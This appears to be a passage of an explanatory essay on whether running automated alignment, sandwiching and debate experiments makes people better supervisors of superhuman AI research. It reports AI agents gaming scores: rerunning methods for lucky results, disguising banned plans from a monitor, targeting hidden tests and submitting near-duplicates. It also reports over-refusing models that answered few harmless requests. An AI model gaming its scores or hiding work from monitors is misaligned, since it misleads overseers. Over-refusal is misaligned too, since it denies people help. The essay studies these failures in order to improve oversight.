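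Wen and colleagues also trained Claude Sonnet 4 with the method that estimates the supervisor's reliability, using Anthropic's production training system and a set of human preferences about helpfulness. The score rose by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The untrained model's preferences between replies had been too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect they asked for those preferences too simply, by having the model choose A or B without reasoning first. The trial covered only one idea, so it is poor evidence that the agents' methods can't work on larger models. But it does show that a PGR of 0.78 on one pair of small models did little to predict the result in the next case.

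The supervisors could find this out only because they had correct answers for each new task. If nobody could have scored the work, the method that did harm on programming would have had the same impressive record as the one that helped.

### Ten failures and 28 researchers

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour that public benchmarks can measure. These include deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and complying with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. For each kind, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to find ways of training a small open model to behave better.

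Having learned from the first study, the supervisors had the agents submit trained models instead of answers and never showed them the test questions. They also hid one benchmark from the agents entirely. The agents' score was a geometric mean across three to five other benchmarks, which falls to zero if any of them fails to improve. A method that closes 90% of the gap to a perfect score on two benchmarks and none of it on a third scores 0, while one that closes 40% on all three scores 40%. Before each training run, an AI monitor checked the code for banned shortcuts, and the agent had to describe its method in a short paper so that it couldn't rewrite its reasoning to suit the result.

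The top-ranked method for each of the ten failures also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark. Separate tests showed why the supervisors needed several measures. When agents worked on making a model resist malicious instructions hidden in documents and had only one benchmark to improve, their best method closed 71% of the gap on it. The same method closed 2% of the gap on one similar benchmark they had not worked on and made the model worse on another (−12%).

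A model can also score well on safety by refusing nearly everything. In another test, some methods produced models that answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. The researchers had anticipated this and automatically rejected any method whose model answered fewer than 58%. Their check on general ability was less sensitive. All ten reported methods passed it, even though scores for following instructions fell in every case, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them, because the samples were too small to detect a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points.

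For a human comparison, 28 safety researchers wrote 30 proposals covering seven of the failures. Each had at least a year's experience, had written a paper on one of the ten failures, and could spend up to eight hours on an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven. But the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, which was most of what the agents did. The agents' score was also the highest of roughly 150 scored attempts, so some of it was luck. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison between people and agents.

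The agents' lead over human researchers on deception was also much larger on average than between the best methods. Anthropic reports that agents closed 85% of the gap on average across several runs, while six researchers' proposals closed 20% on average. But the best agent method was only 20% better than the best human proposal, and both used much the same idea, which was to train the model to give the answer it would give without pressure to lie.

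Starting the agents from a researcher's proposal didn't help. Chen and colleagues compared 30 such runs with 30 in which the agents chose their own direction and found similar results. When agents have a good metric to optimize, experienced people may add little by suggesting methods.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for a slightly stronger model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not had most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5's best attempt closed 65% of the gap on an automated audit of behaviour, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released. This is encouraging for plans in which each model helps to align the next, but the two models were very close in ability, scoring 156 and 158 on a scale that combines many benchmarks.

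### Who watches 1,601 methods?

The agents in the August study proposed 1,601 methods. Reviewing each for 15 minutes would take a person about 400 hours, or ten working weeks. The researchers instead had an AI monitor scan the full record of each attempt, including the agent's written reasoning, and had Claude Opus 4.8 review anything suspicious. Opus 4.8 confirmed cheating in 39 cases. In 26 of these, the agent was rerunning the same method in the hope of a lucky score. Others involved attempts to disguise a banned plan from the monitor, or training data that imitated a benchmark. None of the 39 became a reported method.

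That is reassuring about the cheating the monitor could recognise. But the monitor and the agents both ran on Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor might have overlooked the same things the agents did. Chen and colleagues add that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection and that a model that pursued its score harder could behave worse. The people supervising this study mainly practised setting up a monitor and got less practice reading the work themselves.

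*Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, from the alignment team at Arcadia Impact, gives examples of what a human supervisor can miss. In each of the team's runs, four to six Claude agents worked for about 16 hours and submitted a couple of hundred results. After one run, the researcher in charge thought that all the agents had stayed focused and done valuable work. The team then examined copies of the agents' conversations, taken partway through the run, in which it had asked the agents what they were trying to do. One agent had abandoned its own work to copy a competitor. Another had ignored the public test to work directly on the hidden one, and a third had submitted more than ten near-duplicates to exploit random variation in the score.

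The opposite mistake happened in a run where agents had to gather evidence for a blog post and an AI judge scored the result. Most of them resubmitted almost the same text until it got a higher score, and the researcher dismissed the whole run. But one agent, restarted without its earlier conversation, had begun collecting and analysing data from an alignment forum. It went back to trying to raise its score once it lost first place. In an earlier run of the same task, the team had stepped in and asked for better science, but the agents mostly kept to their original instruction to maximise the score.

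In the team's most successful run, the agents were trying to give a model a hidden behaviour that would survive further training. They reached the maximum score almost immediately, which made the score useless, so they devised harder tests of their own. One run and a repeat are too few to show that agents do better research without a useful score, but they do suggest that a supervisor can't judge a run by how steadily its score rises. As the agents worked, their descriptions of their work also became steadily harder to understand.

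### Which parts of the job did people practise?

The supervisors in the April study did more than set its direction, although Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) says that "direction-setting was the only meaningful role a human played". They chose the problem and built the scorer. To keep the study from reporting shortcuts as discoveries, they also had to notice that some of the best scores were false, decide which methods to disqualify, repair the set-up and choose new tasks for testing the remaining methods.

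People would need these skills to supervise superhuman research, and the supervisors in the April study used them under fairly realistic conditions. Nobody had told the agents to cheat or told the supervisors what kind of cheating to expect, whereas the judges in the debate experiments knew that an adviser might be lying. The agents were also much better than the people at the task itself, at least as measured by PGR.

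Every result had a score, though, and the supervisors had the correct answers used to calculate it. When they doubted a method, they could run it on another labelled dataset. They never had to decide whether a finding was important, or whether several studies that shared an assumption supported a conclusion. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work that came closer to requiring such judgments. They gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers and asked the papers' authors to review the results. The agents completed all the engineering, but the reviewers clearly rejected both submissions. The reviewers had spent months on the same questions, an advantage that supervisors of superhuman research won't have.

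False gains may also be harder to control in open-ended work. *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that agents exploited their scores far more often on open-ended research tasks than on narrow ones.

The supervisors got little practice with ideas beyond their understanding. Wen and colleagues could follow all the agents' methods, including the ones they found alien, and checking the methods took far less time than devising them would have. They expect the methods to become harder to follow if developers reward agents only for results, and suggest also training agents to make their work easy to follow. The short papers in the August study are a step in this direction, but a clear description of a method doesn't show that the measure used to judge it is sound.

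Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, which means finding measures that agents can keep improving on without merely exploiting them. They also question whether agents need taste, a sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, because agents can easily try so many. That argument is strong when a scorer can discard the bad ideas, but weaker when people have to do it, because every extra idea adds to their work.

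If evaluation does become the bottleneck, people will be left with some of the work that is hardest to check. *Three types of automated alignment work* (Cotton-Barratt, 2026) separates running experiments towards a given aim from conceptual research, which includes working out what the aim should be and how to measure it. The agents ran experiments towards a given aim. Carlsmith thinks people have a weak record of reaching agreement in conceptual research, and the supervisors had no scorer for checking whether they had chosen the right thing to measure.

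Anthropic hopes that weak-to-strong methods could eventually help here. If agents found one that worked across many subjects, developers could use it to train models to evaluate fuzzier work, such as how well an agent plans a research project. But the evidence for the method would come from tasks with known answers, so someone would still have to judge whether it worked on research plans. It might not, since Wen and colleagues' second method did well on chat and mathematics but then did harm on programming.

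## Do researchers who run these experiments become better supervisors?

In Anthropic's second study of automated researchers, the supervisors closed loopholes that agents had exploited in the first, so people do learn something from this work. But no one appears to have tested whether the experience makes them better at judging AI research that nobody can fully check. People usually learn that kind of judgement by finding out when they were wrong, and they may not be able to find out with superhuman research as they can in these experiments.

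### How to test the claim

A direct test would randomly assign researchers to spend several months on either sandwiching experiments or ordinary machine learning research. Both groups would then review AI-written papers, some with hidden errors, and the organisers would count the errors each group caught and the sound papers it rejected. Without random assignment, the sandwiching group might do better only because suspicious readers are drawn to that work. Some errors should also be of a kind neither group had seen before, or the test might only measure how well people remember particular tricks.

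A study would need about 390 errors per group, or roughly 20 people judging 20 errors each, to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of errors caught. In practice it would need more, because one person's judgements tend to resemble each other. It would also have to use errors that somebody already knew about, so it would not directly test how well people supervise research that nobody can check.

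### The argument over practice

In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), Cotra proposed that researchers "practice what we eventually want to be good at". One commenter suspected that the resemblance to practice came mostly from her framing of the proposal. Cotra replied that practice was the point, since nobody knew how people could oversee a model that outperformed them, and the work she proposed was a small version of the problem they would eventually face.

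Evan Hubinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), worried that researchers trying to get GPT-3 to give good medical advice would do a lot of engineering specific to medicine, which would teach them little about alignment. He preferred to work directly on getting models to answer truthfully, because researchers could then try many techniques quickly. He also expected practical know-how to build up anyway.

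Cotra answered that researchers should skip the product engineering and treat a useful model only as a sign that they had chosen a hard enough problem. She feared that a project about honesty would drift towards correcting falsehoods people could already spot. Hubinger thought this was a good point, though he still expected some wasted engineering. Cotra agreed that researchers would probably gain the know-how eventually, but thought they would gain it sooner by working on it deliberately.

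Eliezer Yudkowsky, also of MIRI, was more positive than Cotra had expected. He saw sandwiching as a way to test whether a system could avoid fooling people who are easily fooled, with people who are harder to fool checking the results. The test would work only if the system was too weak to fool the checkers too, and if researchers didn't make too many attempts. With enough attempts, they might by luck find a method that satisfied the checkers.

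Yudkowsky also wanted researchers to list the conditions that held in their experiment but might not hold later. For example, the model might have been unable to predict human psychology in detail. This habit would help a supervisor, who has to decide whether an earlier result still applies to a new model. But he doubted that adjusting a model from the outside was the most promising approach, and hoped for ways to find the medical knowledge inside GPT-3 and get the model to use it. If he was right, choosing judges and collecting labels would be practice for a less important job.

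Another commenter argued that people have faced the sandwich problem for centuries. A business owner knows roughly what a contract should achieve but little about law, while the lawyer knows the law but not exactly what the owner wants. Solving the problem would mean that together they write a contract as good as one by an owner who was also a legal expert. The commenter thought that they usually can't, and had seen similar failures between product designers and programmers. They put an 80% probability on there being no solution that works across subjects without major new ideas, and expected the most impressive demonstrations to avoid the hard part.

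Cotra accepted that new ideas might be necessary, but thought that trying to solve the problem could produce them as well as show that they were needed. She also pointed out that researchers had put little effort into the problem so far, so nobody knew how hard it was. Someone else suggested that an owner who could study the relevant law for a year might do as well as an expert. A year of study is too expensive for most contracts, but AI might make an equivalent affordable, for example by simulating a large team of people who each work on a small part of the problem.

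The lawyer example is a good reason to doubt that repetition is enough. Many owners have hired lawyers repeatedly without learning to judge a contract as a lawyer would. But owners get poor feedback, since a badly written clause may cause trouble only years later or never, whereas experts in a sandwiching experiment can point out a mistake the same day. Owners also protect themselves with second opinions and professional licensing, which depend on other experts and so won't help when no person understands the work as well as the AI.

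Cotra's answer was hard to assess at first because few people took up the proposal. A reader who reviewed it about 20 months later found little sandwiching work, although many researchers were using human feedback to train models for particular tasks. Later debate experiments support her answer to some extent, because researchers learned only by running them that more persuasive debaters could make judges more accurate. But this finding improved a method, which researchers can do without becoming better judges themselves.

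### When experience improves judgement

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein set out two conditions for trusting an expert's intuition. The environment must be regular, so that the same clues keep pointing to the same outcomes, and the expert must have had the chance to learn those clues through long practice with quick, clear feedback. They agreed on this even though Kahneman was known for showing how often confident people are wrong, while Klein had studied fire commanders and others whose quick judgements are often right. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, likewise hold that experience produces expertise only when the task is predictable and the feedback is immediate and accurate.

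Firefighting meets both conditions fairly well. A burning building often shows signs that it is about to collapse, and a commander soon finds out whether it does. Picking stocks doesn't meet the first condition, because the price already reflects public information, so an investor can practise for decades and become more confident without becoming more skilled.

| Activity | Do the same clues keep working? | When do people learn whether they were right? |
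|---|---|---|
| Judging a model's answers to exam questions | Mostly, as long as the model stays the same | At once, if researchers show them the answer |
| Developing weak-to-strong methods | Only partly, since a method can help on one task and do harm on another | As soon as a computer scores the student |
| Reviewing superhuman research | Unknown, and each new model may make new kinds of mistakes | Perhaps years later, or never |

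Weak-to-strong experiments give researchers quick, clear feedback, but only on PGR. A researcher could develop good intuitions about which training methods raise PGR without getting any better at judging whether a paper's conclusion follows from its evidence.

Feedback can also be misleading. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early 20th-century physician who seemed to have a gift for predicting which patients would develop typhoid. He examined their tongues by touch without washing his hands between patients, so he was giving them the disease. Someone who reviews an AI's research papers could be misled in a similar way. If developers train the AI on the reviewer's verdicts, the papers will look better each month. The reviewer may conclude that both the AI and their own judgement are improving, even if the errors they miss are as common as ever.

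People can also be skilled at one part of a job and poor at another. Auditors, for instance, may be good at judging hard figures such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise and think it is normal. They warn that it leads to overconfidence, because neither the experts nor the people watching them can easily tell where the skill ends. A researcher who has caught dozens of inflated scores might therefore be too confident in judging whether the framework behind ten papers on scheming is sound.

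These conditions for intuition matter even if reviewing research is mostly slow reasoning, because a reviewer with a thousand claims to check has to decide quickly which ones look suspicious. Trained people also follow their intuition when they know a better method. In an early study by Kahneman and Amos Tversky, statisticians and other experts on research methods, including two who had written statistics textbooks, relied on intuition to choose sample sizes and chose badly. Kahneman and Tversky recommended calculating the sample size instead.

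This suggests that a research team should turn what it learns into written procedures, which also help people who took no part in the experiments. Kahneman and Klein recommend a procedure called a premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has ended in disaster and each person spends two minutes writing down why. Reviewers of the ten papers could imagine that the new model turned out to be scheming, then list the ways all ten papers could have missed it. The shared framework would be a natural answer, but reviewers who had never thought to question it might leave it out.

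One of Cotra's ideas for getting feedback once models outperform the best experts was to compare a stock-picking model trained on people's judgements with one trained on how the stocks performed over the following year. Over many picks, this could show whether the human feedback had brought out the model's full ability. It probably wouldn't teach anyone to recognise a good pick, since the stock market is one of Kahneman and Klein's main examples of a setting where people can't develop intuition. Cotra was also wary of relying on outcomes for long, because a sufficiently capable AI could tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure them.

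Her suggestion about the board game Go is more promising as training for people. Researchers would build tools that let professional players learn new ideas by examining AlphaGo Zero, which plays better than any of them. Players could then try the ideas in real games and soon see whether they worked, a harmless kind of test that few claims about a new model's safety allow.

### Have judges improved with practice?

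The debate study by Michael and colleagues had nearly ideal conditions for learning. Judges saw the correct answer after every debate, and the team met regularly to discuss those that had gone wrong. Six of the 19 participants were members of the research team, so some researchers practised the job themselves. The meetings produced sensible advice, such as asking an adviser for longer quotations, confronting it with the case for the other answer, and not trusting it just because it is cooperative.

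Michael and colleagues gave this feedback to make the judges as effective as possible, but don't appear to report whether accuracy rose over time. The better half of the judges were each right in at least 90% of debates between people, compared with 84% overall, and the top two were right in all 36 that they judged. These differences could reflect talent or luck as much as practice. Even with so much feedback, when judges were at least 95% confident in these debates, they were right only 88% of the time.

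Improvement would also be hard to interpret. Michael and colleagues point out that judges become more familiar with a topic as they work on it. Someone who judges fifty debates about immunology may do better on the last ten because they have learned some immunology. To show they had become a better supervisor, they would have to do better on a subject new to them.

In the study by Khan and colleagues, human judges tended to be underconfident, unlike the language models that judged the same debates. But the researchers had chosen the 21 human judges for the quality of their explanations and how well they agreed with each other, so their good calibration may have had little to do with practice. The study also suggests that better judging could help only so much. The judges' own lapses, such as missing key evidence, contributed to at most 36% of their mistakes in debates, while the honest debater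 had chosen poor quotations in 67%.

Two other studies suggest that a task's set-up can affect how well people's confidence matches their accuracy. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the probability a person gives and the actual outcome, counted as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. Lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Reading a debate improved the average score from 0.272 to 0.231, while talking to a single adviser worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335. These changes took place within a session, so they show the method's immediate effect, not the effect of experience.

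In the first two rounds of *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), the judges were more confident than the researchers had expected. The researchers asked them for detailed comments, then changed the rewards so that abstaining was the better choice unless a judge was at least 75% sure. The researchers learned something useful about managing judges from this. A lab could likewise reward its own reviewers for admitting doubt, as long as it could eventually score some of their answers.

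Carro and colleagues had each person judge only one debate, so their experiments can't show the effect of practice, but they tested whether a debate helped people answer a related question. For example, someone might read a debate about US policy on supersonic aircraft in the 1970s and then answer a question about an accident in 2000. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. They describe this as a benefit that carries over, but a difference this small could easily be due to chance. If it is hard to show that people apply what they have just read to a closely related question, we can't assume that general skill in judging will carry over from exam questions to research.

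### When practice makes people worse

Pilots offer a useful comparison, because researchers can measure how much simulator practice helps them in a real aircraft. One common measure is the transfer effectiveness ratio:

ratio = (flight hours needed without the simulator − flight hours needed after using it) / hours in the simulator

Suppose trainees normally need 10 hours in the air to master a manoeuvre, but only 7 after 4 hours in a simulator. The ratio of flying hours saved to simulator hours is 0.75, so each simulator hour saves an average of 45 minutes of flying. If they need 11 hours in the air after the same simulator practice, the ratio is −0.25, and the practice has slowed their learning.

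Simulators usually help pilots, but an unrealistic one can teach a dangerous habit. In November 2001, American Airlines Flight 587 crashed in New York, killing 265 people, after the first officer's excessive use of the rudder tore off the tail fin. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the airline's training programme had contributed. In one exercise, the simulator temporarily suppressed the effect of the pilot's controls so that the aircraft would roll steeply. Pilots could conclude that they should use the rudder aggressively in turbulence from another aircraft.

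Experience can also mislead when new cases differ from familiar ones. Kahneman and Klein describe nurses who could recognise dangerous infections in newborn babies before blood tests detected them. Some of the signs were the opposite of those in adults, so a nurse who had worked only with adults might confidently misread a baby's condition. Researchers interviewed the experienced nurses about past cases, identified the signs, and taught them to new nurses. This was possible because it soon became clear which babies were ill. With superhuman research, nobody may know which reviewers were right, and so which ones to learn from.

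In the debate study by Michael and colleagues, judges with GPT-4 as their only adviser were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. GPT-4 often defended false answers so badly that it gave itself away. People who practised on it could learn that dishonest advisers sound unconvincing. That rule would have misled them with the human advisers, who were much better at deceiving judges.

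Reviewers can also learn a bad habit from the share of false claims in an experiment. Suppose a warning sign appears in 60% of flawed papers and 10% of sound ones. If half of the practice papers are flawed, a paper with the sign has an 86% chance of being flawed, and reviewers learn to reject it. If only 2% of papers are flawed in real work, the chance falls to 11%, and most of the papers they reject will be sound. Reviewers should still look closely at papers with the sign, but they would have to unlearn the habit of rejecting them.

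### Which lessons are likely to last?

Researchers are most likely to carry over lessons about designing experiments. Khan and colleagues, for example, had a critic help their AI debaters refine their arguments. The new arguments won more often, but they were also longer. The researchers therefore had the debaters write arguments of 100, 200 and 300 words, and found that the model acting as judge favoured longer ones. They then limited the length so that a debater couldn't win just by writing more. Checking whether something irrelevant raised a score would also help someone who reviews a superhuman AI's experiments, because this can happen however advanced the research is.

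The precautions in Anthropic's second study are better evidence of learning than anything from the debate experiments, because the supervisors changed what they did on a new task. But the precautions were mainly against kinds of cheating the supervisors already knew about. They don't show that the supervisors would recognise a new kind, or notice a mistaken assumption in work that involved no cheating.

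A habit of expecting an answer key could do harm. Michael and colleagues told judges to choose the answer that the question's writer had marked as correct. Some questions were ambiguous or contained mistakes, so judges benefited from considering what the writer had in mind. Research has no such writer, and a reviewer who looks for the expected answer may settle for what most people in the field believe. Researchers may also get used to settling a problem by revealing the key, and become less willing to leave a question open.

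Most weak-to-strong experiments could also lead researchers to expect a cooperative student. When the student gives a strange answer, they learn to ask whether its labels were poor or its training went on too long, but they get little practice asking whether the model had a reason to give that answer. Debate experiments provide some of this practice, but their judges are suspicious from the start, so they never have to work out when to become suspicious.

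Researchers could try to weaken both habits by withholding the answers for several months, adding some questions that the evidence can't settle, and replacing the cooperative model with a misleading one without telling the judges when. They would still have to reveal the answers at the end so that the judges could learn from their mistakes.
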